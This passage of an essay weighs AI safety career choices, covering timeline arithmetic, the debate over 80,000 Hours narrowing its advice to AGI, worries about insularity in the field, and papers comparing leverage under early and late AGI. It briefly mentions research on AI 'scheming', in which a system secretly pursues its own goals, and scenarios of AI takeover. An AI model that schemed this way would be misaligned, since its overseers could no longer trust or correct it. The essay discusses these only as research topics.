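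The value of the graduate's gamble depends heavily on the chance of promotion, which Todd's comparison leaves out. Suppose a graduate needs until January 2037 to become ten times as useful. Kokotajlo's March figures gave a 24% chance that AGI would not have arrived by then, so a year of work in 2037 would be worth an expected 2.4 times a year of work now. But if only one graduate in ten succeeds and the rest become no more useful, graduates become 1.9 times as useful on average, and the expected value falls to less than half that of a year of work now. With Ord's median of 2038, the same graduate would roughly break even. If success made a person 100 times as useful, at the same one-in-ten odds, the gamble would have a higher expected value than working now on either forecast.

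That calculation also assumes that people must choose between helping and advancing their careers, but they can often do both. Todd recalled that 80,000 Hours made a small call for people to work on AI in about 2016, after an AI system beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Those who responded now often hold senior positions in nonprofits, safety teams and governments. They built their career capital by working on the problem when the field was small and had few established people.

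### Which people should train first

The 80,000 Hours primer applies the same reasoning in its age rule, which recommends building career capital for people under 24 and using existing skills for those over 30. Those between 25 and 30 could do either. Age is only a rough guide to how much a person still has to gain. A 35-year-old who has to learn a new profession may be closer to a student, and the primer gives people who need to retrain the same advice as beginners.

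Todd also argued in the primer that useful work would continue after AGI arrived. He thought AGI might be three to five years away, and expected unusually good opportunities to continue for one to ten years afterwards, while AI improved rapidly and companies began using it. That gave a total of 4 to 15 years, so he concluded that spending a year to become 30% more productive or influential was "probably a good deal".

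If someone with N useful years left starts work now and achieves one unit of impact a year, they achieve N units in total. If they instead train for the first year and then achieve 1.3 units a year, the total is 1.3(N − 1). The two totals are equal when 0.3N = 1.3, which makes N about 4.3 years. Training therefore yields slightly less impact at the short end of Todd's period and clearly more at the long end.

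The result assumes that every year is equally valuable, but Todd thought the most important moments would probably come when companies first deploy systems powerful enough to determine the course of the future. The right-hand columns show the result if the final year counts as much as three ordinary ones.

| Useful years left | Work now | Train first | Work now, final year counts triple | Train first, final year counts triple |
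|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.6 | 5 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.9 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 11.7 | 12 | 14.3 |
| 15 | 15 | 18.2 | 17 | 20.8 |

With the extra weight on the final year, training breaks even at about 2.3 years instead of 4.3. Training is worthwhile whenever the first year accounts for less than about 23% of the total value of the period. Someone who agrees with Jurkovic that the best chance to secure a pause is in the next 6 to 12 months would put the first year's share far higher, and should not spend that year training.

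The assumption that people achieve nothing while they train is too pessimistic for many programmes, such as MATS, whose fellows do research during their fellowship. If the training year still produced half the usual impact, the break-even point would fall to 2.7 years. But people also learn on the job, and the primer's 30% gain is relative to what they would otherwise have done. If a first year of work would have made someone 20% more productive, a year of training has to make them 56% more productive to meet that 30% figure. Few courses could reliably do that for someone who already has a good job offer.

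Longer preparation is much harder to justify. Over a thirty-year career, the policy essay's six-year doctorate had to raise productivity by 25% to make up for the time it took. Over 15 years the required increase would be 67%, and over ten years it would be 150%. The primer's case for a year of training therefore gives little support to a doctorate, unless the student does useful research along the way.

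Nobody knows N, and the calculation supports Ord once that uncertainty is included. Suppose someone sees a 75% chance of having three useful years and a 25% chance of having 15. Working now has an expected value of 6 units, and training first has 6.5. Training is the better choice even though it will probably turn out to have been a mistake, because it loses only 0.4 units if time is short and gains 3.2 if it is long. A person who planned only for the most likely date would wrongly choose to work now. Working now would become the better choice if each year in the short scenario were worth more than about 2.7 years in the long one.

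The period has also become shorter since Todd estimated it. His evidence ran to the end of 2024, so if AGI arrives when he expected, someone starting now has roughly 2 to 13 years. A year of training is still worthwhile over most of that range, but it is now risky if AGI is only about two years away.

### Steps that are useful whatever the date

Some choices depend much less on the forecast. 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* recommends skills that are quick to learn for their value, that transfer between jobs, and that AI is likely to make more valuable. Someone who learns such a skill in a few months can use it soon if AGI is close, and can take it to other jobs if AGI comes later. In Qureshi's interview, Todd gave the example of a student who could become a consultant but wonders whether to train as a plumber, because AI will take longer to automate manual work. He advised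 against it, since white-collar jobs still pay much better and it could be a long time before that changed. He thought the student would do better to look for office work that depends on management or social skills.

For people who remain unsure, the primer recommends small tests much like Beard's, then trying one role for 3 to 12 months and reconsidering. Todd thought two years of excellent work in another field would lead to more opportunities than four years of mediocre work directly on AI. He also told everyone to have a backup plan, or to choose steps that would leave them in a reasonable position if AGI took much longer or never came.

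## The objection that the advice has become too narrow

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on AGI and do little or no new research on careers in other fields, though people who want a backup plan outside AI need that advice. In the long EA Forum discussion that followed, some of the critics worked on AI themselves, and several understood why the staff had made this choice. They objected to losing a general service that led people to many causes, and to a central EA organisation acting as though the debate over which cause matters most had been settled in favour of AI. Elsewhere, critics have worried that people who enter AI safety through the same few courses and employers end up thinking alike.

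### The loss of a general entry point

A commenter called Rocky, who was "even excited" about the new direction, still wanted 80,000 Hours to launch a sister organisation for it and keep at least a small version of the old service under the old name. The old service had been refined over thirteen years, ranked high in web searches and was trusted, and Rocky thought newer projects could not replace it in the short term. Rocky also argued that if transformative AI is five years away, specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics need to be doing their most effective work now, whether or not they believe the forecasts.

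Cody, a member of staff, replied that the organisation had considered a separate AI website and might still build one. But it had to decide what to do with its existing staff and website, and the site did not convey how urgent the organisation thought AI was. Cody wanted to be honest with readers about that. The old articles would stay online, and the general career guide would remain central to the site. Cody agreed that nuclear and biological risks were important, and said the new strategy included work on them where it helped AI go better.

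Arden Koehler, who led the web programme, gave a more practical reason for not founding a second organisation, which was that it would take a lot of time and work when staff thought the shift was urgent. A second website was still possible, but Koehler leaned slightly against it, partly because it would need time to build an audience.

University group organisers expected the most immediate trouble. Noah, an organiser at the University of Chicago, said that the group ended its introductory course by asking students to sign up for advice from 80,000 Hours. Organisers were already uneasy about this because the advice leaned towards AI, and they would now probably stop. Another commenter said that sending students there would feel like "a bit of a bait and switch". Someone else replied that if the advisers held strong views, it was better for students to know that than to see an appearance of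 openness. Staff suggested that groups offer students several advice services and recommend 80,000 Hours with a warning about what it might overlook.

Narrower advice could also lose AI safety some recruits. Romain, who had managed the French translation of the career guide, first came across EA while looking for ways to do good at work, and would have skipped a website about AI careers. By 2024, the largest share of his donations went to AI. Another commenter, zdgroff, cited a survey in which about 30% of people who identified with EA said they would not have got involved had it not focused on their top cause. For most of them, that cause was not existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects.

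That survey covers only people who had already joined, so it leaves out anyone who might join because of AI. Koehler accepted that the audience might shrink but hoped to reach new people, such as older professionals who respond to urgency. Koehler also thought a smaller audience could still achieve more if told plainly what the staff believed, because careers differ so much in impact. Romain warned that a narrow focus on AI could shrink the supply of effective do-gooders, including donors, by 13.5%. Koehler did not estimate how many new people might join.

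The 80,000 Hours podcast gives the clearest measure of the narrowing. Luisa, who works on it, reported that about 12 of the 38 main episodes in 2024 were about AI, and that the team expected the share to reach roughly 80% over the following two years. At the 2024 pace, this would cut episodes on other subjects from 26 a year to about 8. The team hoped to release more episodes, which would reduce the loss, but Luisa still expected far fewer on other subjects and was sad about it. One listener thought those episodes drew few people away from AI, because most people inspired by an interview to work on insect welfare would not have worked on AI instead. If so, cutting them would mainly save staff time. The listener suggested letting other groups record episodes for the same feed, with 80,000 Hours keeping a veto.

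How much the change matters therefore depends on whether other organisations can take over. Conor, who worked on the job board, pointed out that Probably Good, a career advice service, covered global health more fully, and that Animal Advocacy Careers covered animal welfare. Nick Laing, one of the most critical commenters, called such groups "minnows" by comparison. Another commenter argued that an organisation has a special duty to serve everyone only when it runs something close to a natural monopoly, such as the EA Forum, and that career advice isn't one. This commenter broadly accepted the change but would have liked more notice so that others could prepare.

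One critic argued that EA should have at least one adviser covering every cause, and that 80,000 Hours should be that adviser because it was the best candidate. The reply was that EA also needed a strong adviser on AI careers right away, and 80,000 Hours was the best candidate for that too. On this view, it could not do both jobs well, so the choice depended on which one another organisation could more easily learn to do.

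Short timelines favour 80,000 Hours' choice. If AGI is near, people who already know how to advise on AI careers need to do so now, whereas other advisers have years to build up a general service if AGI is far off. But this is only reassuring if someone pays for that service and enough people hear about it. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the EA community, said there would be gaps to fill and that 80,000 Hours was leaving "big shoes".

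Laing also thought the announcement was tone deaf, because it hardly mentioned the people it would hurt or the newcomers EA might lose. Niel Bowerman apologised for the hurt and said he was grateful for work on global health and animal welfare. He added that the purpose of 80,000 Hours was to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to get people into EA. Laing replied that it still played an enormous part in bringing them in. Much of the dispute arises because 80,000 Hours follows its own mission, while other groups had come to rely on a service it never promised to keep providing.

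### Whether the choice of cause is now closed

Some effective altruists prioritise AI because of longtermism, the view that shaping the far future is a top moral priority. In the discussion, zdgroff, who worked on AI full-time and was mostly persuaded by longtermism, still thought central EA organisations should not commit themselves to one cause. zdgroff argued that putting existential risk first might depend on "fanatical" reasoning, which lets a small chance of an enormous benefit outweigh a much more certain good. It seemed wise to give some weight to causes that do not need such reasoning, such as ending factory farming. Timelines had shortened, but zdgroff did not think it obvious that the case for AGI being an existential risk had become stronger.

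How soon AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be are separate questions. A person could expect AGI in 2028 and still think it will probably be safe. Shorter timelines make work on AI more urgent for people who already think it dangerous, but they give others much less reason to change causes.

Several commenters replied that people don't need longtermism to care about dying. One suggested that campaigning for a pause might gain extra time for a few billion dollars a year. With about eight billion people alive, the commenter put the cost at about a dollar per year of healthy life, which would be very cheap. But this estimate is right only if the money would secure the pause and everyone would otherwise die. If there were only a 1% chance that both were true, the cost would rise to about $100. The case for AI safety work therefore doesn't have to depend on the far future. But if the far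 future is left out, the comparison with global health depends on how likely the money is to secure a pause and how likely everyone is to die without one, and nobody knows either probability well.

Koehler agreed that it was neither certain nor obvious that AI was the most pressing problem, but said this was 80,000 Hours' best guess and Koehler's own. Koehler did not think the view required fanaticism. For Koehler, being impartial between causes means looking for the most important problem and telling readers about it, so an organisation can reach an answer and still be impartial. 80,000 Hours had long given existential risk more priority than the wider EA community did, and Koehler hoped that community would continue to work on many issues. If AI progressed slowly, the organisation's reputation might suffer, but Koehler would still feel good about having stated its uncertain views openly.

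This answers the charge that staff think the question is settled, but it is less convincing about how they would find out they were wrong. In the announcement, 80,000 Hours set a fairly high threshold for changing course and promised to identify signs that the strategy was failing. Its examples were new information about the likely path of AI and about its own ability to help. They did not include evidence that another cause had become more promising, and an organisation that has stopped investigating other careers is less likely to find such evidence. It can still learn from outside researchers, as the job board does when it relies on charity evaluators such as GiveWell. Readers can also use the career guide to compare causes, as Cody pointed out.

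Some critics thought 80,000 Hours had been too mild. Geoffrey Miller objected to the phrase "helping the transition to AGI go well" because he saw no credible way for it to go well. He thought the organisation had done harm by encouraging talented young people to join AI companies, which talked about risk but kept racing towards AGI. He wanted 80,000 Hours to campaign to shut down AGI development. Koehler was more hopeful about alignment and more doubtful that the whole world would give up such a profitable technology, but said the new focus included working out how a long pause could succeed.

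Another commenter feared that AI under human control would spread factory farming on an enormous scale, which might be worse than no future at all. Cody replied that one of the organisation's aims was to prevent a permanent commitment to terrible values. People who agree on prioritising AI can still disagree about whether to build it, who should control it and whose welfare counts. The advice has broadened in this respect since 2025. Wiblin's November 2026 projects include pressing governments to slow the race between companies, which is much closer to what Miller wanted.

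### Whether people in the field think alike

Newcomers to AI safety now follow quite similar paths. Beard's guide starts them on readings from 80,000 Hours or BlueDot, and BlueDot and MATS have had people in common from the start. Many of the organisations also have the same donors. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity* in Transformer, a publication about AI, Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so the publication shares a backer with the community it was criticising.

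In interviews with Transformer, researchers linked some of this insularity to timelines. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone expecting AGI to take off within two years might feel there was no time to stand around writing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and compared three months at the frontier of AI to three years elsewhere. Researchers who skip formal papers miss the chance to get feedback from reviewers who don't share their assumptions.

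Short timelines are only part of the explanation. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. Of these reasons, only being too busy has much to do with urgency. Researchers throughout machine learning also prefer to post papers online before review, and the reviewing is often poor because overworked academics increasingly hand it to ChatGPT. For commercial reasons, AI companies also restrict what their staff can publish.

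Hiring through personal contacts also has mixed causes. Alex Altair, who was choosing people for a new research team, told Transformer that taking someone he knew was far easier than vetting a stranger. A small employer in any field would feel the same, but the temptation to hire acquaintances grows when people believe AGI is only a few years away.

Insularity has caused some visible problems. Researchers who study language processing complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network produces its answers, kept rediscovering existing methods. In an article, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in this subject misguided and blamed it on the preferences of grantmakers and Anthropic's leaders. But Google DeepMind announced the same week that it was pulling back from some of this work, so at least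 one large employer could change direction even when the subject was fashionable.

A more serious worry is that researchers who share a fear will find evidence for it too easily. Transformer quotes a paper on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues goals of its own. The paper compares studies of scheming with ape research from about fifty years ago, when scientists who hoped that apes could learn language read too much into the animals' behavior. It notes that most papers on scheming came from a small, close-knit group with overlapping authorship, whose members had argued that AGI could arrive soon. It treats scheming as a serious danger and calls for stricter tests for that reason. The comparison shows how researchers could make such a mistake, but showing that they have would require repeating the experiments independently.

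Richard Ngo, whose 2023 advice encouraged many people to enter the field, has since become one of its harsher critics. In *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), a series of posts on the history of AI alignment, he argues that the alignment community planned to advance safety faster than AI's capabilities and mostly did the opposite, while parts of it gained a lot of power. He blames a habit he calls "jumping down the slippery slope", in which people become so sure something is inevitable that they see little harm in contributing to it, and end up bringing it about sooner. Short timelines could encourage this habit. Someone convinced that AGI will arrive by 2028 whatever they do may feel less guilty about joining a company that is building it.

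Ngo also gives an example in *What just happened?* of how dissent can be discouraged. He describes rereading an old post and finding that he had strongly downvoted it, probably because he feared the community would alienate OpenAI. He was horrified at how sycophantic he had been. This is one person's memory, but forum readers mostly see what other members have voted up, so a few people acting on the same fear could have hidden a lot of criticism.

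Commenters on *What just happened?* offered a simpler explanation for the field's record, which was that improving AI was easier than aligning it, and that drawing attention to AGI was bound to make some people race to build it. If no available plan would have turned out better, the record is not evidence of bad thinking. Another commenter thought that Anthropic had done more good alignment work than whichever company might have taken its place, and would probably support efforts to pause. The prediction about a pause has looked weaker since Dario Amodei rejected one in November. Ngo does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, but he wants people to ask why a community so often achieved the opposite of what it intended.

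Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, argued that bad strategy was not new. Years earlier, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which helped to found the field, had planned to build a safe, self-improving AI with a small team and perhaps only one philosopher. Ngo replied that this plan was at least likely to fail harmlessly, because it began with theory. If Dai is right, poor collective judgement predates the recent forecasts and the training programmes, so neither can be its main cause.

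Ngo also thinks that most alignment research no longer even aims at deep new concepts, which would narrow the range of subjects people enter. One commenter answered that intelligence is probably too complicated for simple theories like those in physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin. Another commenter added that hardly anyone had seriously tried to find such theories, compared with the effort spent on improving AI systems. Counting subjects cannot settle whether the advice is too narrow, because researchers who crowd into a few areas may be copying one another or may have good reasons to think that the other areas are unpromising.

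A monoculture would be easier to see in people's beliefs, and the evidence about those is mixed. Borretti (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Thought-Terminating Cliche*, writes that many people in AI safety share one vision of a good future, in which they solve alignment, build superintelligence and let it take over the world for humanity's benefit. Yet the people giving career advice disagree sharply about other things. Ord's and Jurkovic's forecasts are about ten years apart. Some campaign for a pause, and others want to help AI companies build safely. Nearly all of them believe that AI is the problem to work on, and the courses do the most to select people who believe this.

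Training programmes could easily test this by asking participants, before and after a course, when they expect AGI, how dangerous they think it is and which strategies they favour. A good course should produce some agreement, since students learn the same facts. But if their answers converged on questions that still divide specialists, the course would probably be teaching them what to think. Programmes could compare the answers with the disagreements that BlueDot found among specialists in 2025.

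The wider range of jobs that Todd recommended in 2026 is evidence against a narrow field in one sense, because lawyers, accountants and engineers bring professional standards and contacts that alignment researchers lack. Employers also hire many people who were never in the 80,000 Hours database, so the field does not recruit from a single network. But an accountant who joins through the same course as the researchers may share most of their views on AI. Employers may add to this similarity by expecting applicants to understand their approach, because in a short interview it can be hard to tell a candidate who disagrees with that approach from one who has not read about it.

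## Does planning for early AGI achieve more?

People who agree that AI is the problem to work on still have to choose which AGI arrival date to plan for. They can compare dates by multiplying the probability of each by their leverage, meaning how much difference they could make if AGI arrived then. The best date to plan for may not be the most likely one. Someone who thinks AGI is more likely to arrive in 2035 than in 2028 may still do more good by preparing for 2028, if one extra person makes much more difference when time is short. Someone else may expect AGI in 2028 but have nothing useful to offer by then, and so may do more good by preparing for a later date.

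### Kidd's method

*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, published by Ryan Kidd of MATS in March 2023, proposed a simple way to choose which AGI date to plan for. "Argmax" means the option that produces the highest value, and the tilde means "roughly". Kidd asked readers to write down how likely they thought AGI was to arrive in 2027, 2032 and 2042, and the plan they would follow if they were certain of each date. They should then estimate how much their work under each plan would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe, multiply that estimate by the probability of the plan's date, and work towards the plan with the highest result.

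Kidd had seen people enter the field, come to believe that AGI was near and catastrophe likely, and immediately drop everything to do research that might pay off if AGI came early. He worried that many of them lacked the skills and research experience to make much difference before then. He thought most people would get much better at some parts of research by doing a doctorate in a top laboratory, and much better at software engineering and operations by working in emerging technology.

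He also warned readers not to adjust their probabilities to justify a plan they already preferred, and asked them to consider how the field would change if everyone used the method. He wrote the post in thirty minutes after thinking about the idea for a few hours. The method organises guesses, so its results depend on the quality of those guesses.

Commenters mostly accepted the method but questioned the estimates people would put into it. One thought that newcomers overestimate how long they need to train, since a few people had contributed within their first year, though those few generally had a background in machine learning. Another thought that people who choose research underestimate what they could quickly achieve through governance or outreach. If so, some of the people Kidd worried about could have been useful by 2027 in a different job.

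A third commenter pointed out that a plan also affects what a person learns. Someone who is certain of the date has no reason to look for evidence about it, so the plans Kidd asks for leave out the value of learning more. A year of varied work might show someone that they are poor at research and good at policy, which would change every later estimate.

Kidd told another commenter that readers could choose different years. Anyone using the method now would have to, because 2027 is only weeks away. His general position seems to have changed little. In a later comment, he called the field's urgency justified and said he thought AGI was near. But he also thought many people rejected by AI safety programmes would do best to get a doctorate in computer science or take an ordinary technology job.

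### A worked example

The impact figures below are invented. They describe someone in 2023 who could enter AI safety work immediately or train first. The third plan is a compromise, a job that teaches research skills while the person does some useful work. The last two columns show each plan's average impact weighted by the probability of each date, first with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30% for the three dates, then with 70%, 20% and 10%.

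| Plan | AGI in 2027 | AGI in 2032 | AGI in 2042 | Total at 30/40/30 | Total at 70/20/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter now | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Train first | 0 | 8 | 9 | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| Job that teaches skills | 4 | 7 | 7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

Of the first two plans, training first scores much higher with the first set of probabilities, and entering now scores much higher with the second. If the probabilities of the two later dates stay in a ratio of 4 to 3, the plans tie when *p*, the probability of AGI in 2027, is about 49%. In those later worlds, entering now is worth about 3.57 on average and training first about 8.43, a difference of 4.86, so the tie occurs when 5*p* = 4.86(1 − *p*).

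If the probabilities of the other two dates stay in the same 4 to 3 ratio, 2027 becomes the most likely of the three dates once its probability passes about 36%. This person should still train first if that probability is between 36% and 49%, even though 2027 is then the most likely date for AGI.

Kidd's shortcut counts only what a plan achieves in the world it was meant for, instead of adding up each row. With the first set of probabilities, the plan for 2027 scores 1.5, the plan for 2032 scores 3.2 and the plan for 2042 scores 2.7, so the person should train. With the second set, the scores are 3.5, 1.6 and 0.9, so they should enter now. The shortcut gives the same answers as the full sum here, and it needs only three estimates of impact instead of the nine needed to compare three plans across three worlds.

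The shortcut can miss the compromise, which has the highest total with both sets of probabilities. Because the compromise is not the best plan for any single date, it would never appear on a list of plans for people who were certain of the date. Kidd suggested blending plans, which is partly what his tilde stands for, but mainly to people who wanted to be sure of having some impact. In this example, blending is also best for someone who cares only about average impact.

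The result depends heavily on how much entering now is worth if AGI arrives in 2027. If that value were 10 instead of 5, entering now would be better than training once the probability of AGI in 2027 passed about 33%. People who favour planning for early AGI usually think the value should be large.

### Why one person might matter more if AGI comes early

The main reason to think planning for early AGI achieves more is neglectedness: an extra person matters more when few others are working on a problem. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gave this argument a mathematical form. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred, each doubling of the total work adds roughly the same amount to the chance of solving it. The value of an extra year of work is therefore inversely proportional to the total. If AGI comes early, less work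 will have been done by then, so each extra year counts for more. People who enter the field in the 2030s can help only if AGI comes late, so preparing for early AGI falls to people working now.

Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years later, using estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median estimates made early AI only 0.22 times as likely as late AI. But they thought work on early AI could be 1.5 times as well targeted, and that late AI would eventually receive ten times as much work. Multiplied together, these figures make an extra year of work on early AI about 3.3 times as valuable as a year on late AI. Individual estimates of how much more work late AI would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times. The lowest estimate makes work on late AI about twice as valuable as work on early AI, while the highest makes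 work on early AI about ten times as valuable.

This argument becomes stronger the faster the field grows. In an online debate about academic careers, one participant suggested that if the field kept growing at its then-current rate, a world with AGI in 20 years might have almost 1,000 times as much total effort as a world with AGI in five. That would require growth of about 57% a year for two decades, which would take the field from the roughly 1,100 full-time workers that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts to more than nine million.

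The same analysis puts annual growth at 21% for technical staff and about 30% for everyone else. Total effort over 20 years would be about 28 times the total over five years at the first rate, and about 70 times at the second. These rates may be too low, because the analysis assumes that each organisation had its current staff from the year it began, which overstates the field's early size. The author's totals for the whole field, 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, imply growth of about 40% a year and a ratio of about 190, though the later count also covered more organisations. The advantage of early scenarios could therefore be very large and still be far below 1,000.

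The participant who suggested 1,000 did not settle on it either. After allowing for the problem becoming easier to work on over time, they guessed that work loses about nine-tenths of its value for each decade AGI is delayed. Someone else guessed that the value falls by a factor of three to five per decade. Even a factor of three would make a year of work about five times as valuable if AGI arrives in five years rather than 20.

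All of this applies to people who do research themselves. Cotton-Barratt also modelled work that brings more people into the field, assuming that work today leads to more work later. If someone increases the total amount of work by 1% now, it stays 1% higher however large the field becomes, so growth no longer favours the early scenario. On the same researchers' estimates, such work was worth about 50% more when aimed at late AI than at early AI. He thought the truth lay between the two models, and he weakly favoured giving early AI more attention than it was getting.

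His figures are out of date. "Within 20 years" meant by 2035, and most forecasts that people in AI safety use today put AGI before then or soon after, so 0.22 is far too low. The structure of the argument still works for comparing, say, 2028 with 2035, but a reader would have to supply new numbers.

A year earlier, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about research. He called people "nearsighted" about time, because it is harder to know what would help against a more distant danger. In a survey, experts had given even odds of human-level AI by 2040. With that much time, he thought specific research might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while recruiting people or improving the field's direction might be worth ten times as much as doing so later. He expected the best career advice to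 shift over the coming decades from building the movement, to gathering flexible resources such as money and influence, to specialist technical work. Shorter timelines bring that last stage forward, so career advisers could have accepted Ord's reasoning throughout and still changed their advice.

Ryan Greenblatt gave further reasons to plan for early AGI in a comment on Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*. He thought researchers could aim their work more precisely when less was going to change before AGI arrived, and that people think more clearly about events that are close. He expected early AGI to be riskier and thought most kinds of work achieve more in a riskier world. Since he also saw a good chance of AI fully automating AI research within a few years, he concluded that most of the field's talent should focus on short timelines.

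Greater risk increases leverage only up to a point. One more person can do very little if a catastrophe is almost certain or almost impossible. Greenblatt acknowledged that this part of his argument depended on his estimate of the risk.

Ord already accepted much of this. In his essay, he acknowledges that neglectedness sometimes matters more than the risk that a project will finish too late. In July he told Wiblin that work for short timelines was also more concrete and addressed the period when society would be least prepared. He objected to telling everyone to work only on projects that would produce results within a year or two.

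### Forethought's case for later dates

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor compared three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They asked in which of these cases extra effort would do the most good, regardless of how likely each was. They called the paper a rough research note and said they were less confident than usual in its conclusions.

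MacAskill and Taylor distinguished two ways to improve the long-term future. One is to make an AI takeover less likely. The benefit equals the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The other is to make that future better, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. Its benefit equals the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover. They thought that people who argue about leverage usually look only at how far they can reduce the risk and overlook how much the future they save would be worth.

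They expected that future to be best if automation came around 2035. If it came in 2027, AI would probably improve very fast, mainly through better software, and governments would have little warning. A single company or country might gain overwhelming power. A later date would give institutions time to adapt to AI and use it themselves, and would allow more years of progress in science and philosophy. But it would also make China more likely to lead, which in their view made extreme concentration of power more likely, and would expose the world to more years of risk from engineered pandemics and war between great powers.

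To estimate the size of the effect, each of them guessed four probabilities for each date and multiplied them.

| Chance, assuming no AI takeover | Taylor: 2027, 2035, 2045 | MacAskill: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| Power going to people with good enough values | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
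| Those people reflecting and bargaining well | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
| Published product | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |

By Taylor's estimates, the future is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and by MacAskill's it is worth 54% more. Both rank 2045 last, although Taylor's four figures for that date multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. Most of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the rows on values and reflection, which are also the hardest to estimate. Taylor described several of her figures as illegible guesses. Both said they might easily have ranked 2027 first if they had made the estimates on another day.

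The other half of the calculation is how much risk a person can remove. With more time, the field can grow before the critical period. MacAskill and Taylor thought growth of 10% to 25% a year was plausible. They based this on past growth in the number of people in EA and the money they had committed, excluding FTX's, according to a footnote in the EA Forum copy, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*. Between 2027 and 2035, growth at those rates would multiply the field's resources by about two to six. If AI then improved more slowly, the field might also be able to use large numbers of AI systems as human-level researchers while people could still control them.

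But governments, companies and other donors would also have longer to notice the danger and spend money on it. There would be less risk left to remove, and other people might remove it anyway. MacAskill and Taylor agreed that here the neglectedness argument favours early dates. They thought people who already know the field and can do useful work immediately could plausibly reduce the risk at least 30% to 50% more in the 2027 scenario, enough to make up for the less valuable future. Donors probably could not, because there would be too little time to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars.

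Those thresholds assume that both dates are equally likely. Someone who thought 2035 twice as likely as 2027 would need to achieve between 2.6 and 3.1 times as much in the earlier scenario as in the later one. An experienced alignment researcher might manage that, but a student who will spend most of 2027 learning the subject almost certainly could not. Forethought's exception for direct work therefore supports Kidd's warning to beginners more than it supports urging them to hurry.

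Work on making the future better, as opposed to preventing an AI takeover, achieves more if AGI arrives late. MacAskill and Taylor thought humanity was more likely to avoid a takeover if it had longer to prepare, so improvements to the future were less likely to be wasted. They also saw one reason early AGI might be safer. Current AI systems learn from human writing and so pick up a good understanding of human values, and systems built by a later method might be less safe.

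They could not tell whether a person could improve the future more if AGI arrived late or early. People would understand the problem better after another decade or two, since researchers had only recently begun to study dangers such as gradual disempowerment in depth. But the AI safety community has close contacts at the leading companies today, and would probably lose influence if a government took over AI development or if China moved ahead. On balance, they tentatively advised people doing this work to plan for a date such as 2045. Greenblatt found this the most sympathetic counterargument. He doubted that a large share of people should work on improving the future, and that such work achieved more with longer timelines, but he was very uncertain about both.

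Career advice for the field as a whole also depends on how many people are already planning for each date. A reader of the EA Forum version of *Broad Timelines* disputed Ord's view that the field was already preparing strongly for early AI, arguing that the field put too much effort into alignment research and too little into gaining time. The reader had seen almost no reports on how to solve problems other than alignment if AGI came soon. The number of people who expect early AGI is a poor guide to how well the field has prepared for it, because a person can feel great urgency and still be working on something that needs ten years.

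### Whether planning for early AGI does harm if it comes late

Greenblatt also argued that little is lost by planning for early AGI if AGI arrives later. He expected most of the work to remain useful in a slower world and usually to do little damage there. He thought work designed for a slower world would be less useful if AGI came early. MacAskill and Taylor partly agreed, because researchers who prepare for an early date form a community that can turn to other problems later. But they thought some slow projects have to start now, such as building up AI safety research in China.

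One reader of Ord's essay doubted that the damage would be small. The reader thought Anthropic and other companies had justified building the most advanced AI by saying that AGI might arrive soon and that careful people should be at the front when it did. The reader also thought these companies had then pushed the technology forward for everyone. If AGI would otherwise have taken decades, such a company would have used up some of the time that safety researchers needed.

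Another reader replied that the advice was not meant for employees of those companies, arguing that they have no real influence because the companies exist to build AGI and would do so whatever their staff believed. A commenter pointed out in response that employees choose to join and stay, and that donors who support the companies for safety reasons also make a choice. The advice does reach such people, since Jurkovic and Shlegeris both treated AI companies as places where safety researchers might work.

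Greenblatt and his critic were largely thinking of different jobs. Testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour or drafting safety laws is unlikely to make AGI arrive sooner, and someone could do the same work in 2040. But someone who joins an AI company to work on safety might also help it build stronger models sooner, and nobody in the discussion estimated how often that happens.

Even harmless work could damage the field's reputation. Cotton-Barratt warned in 2015 that if too much of it assumed AI was coming soon, the field might look silly when AI did not arrive on schedule, and people would pay less attention to the more likely danger later. Ord expects some of this in 2027, because many people heard of the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction. Researchers can reduce this reputational risk by giving a range of dates, but that will be harder for a campaign that depends on a deadline.

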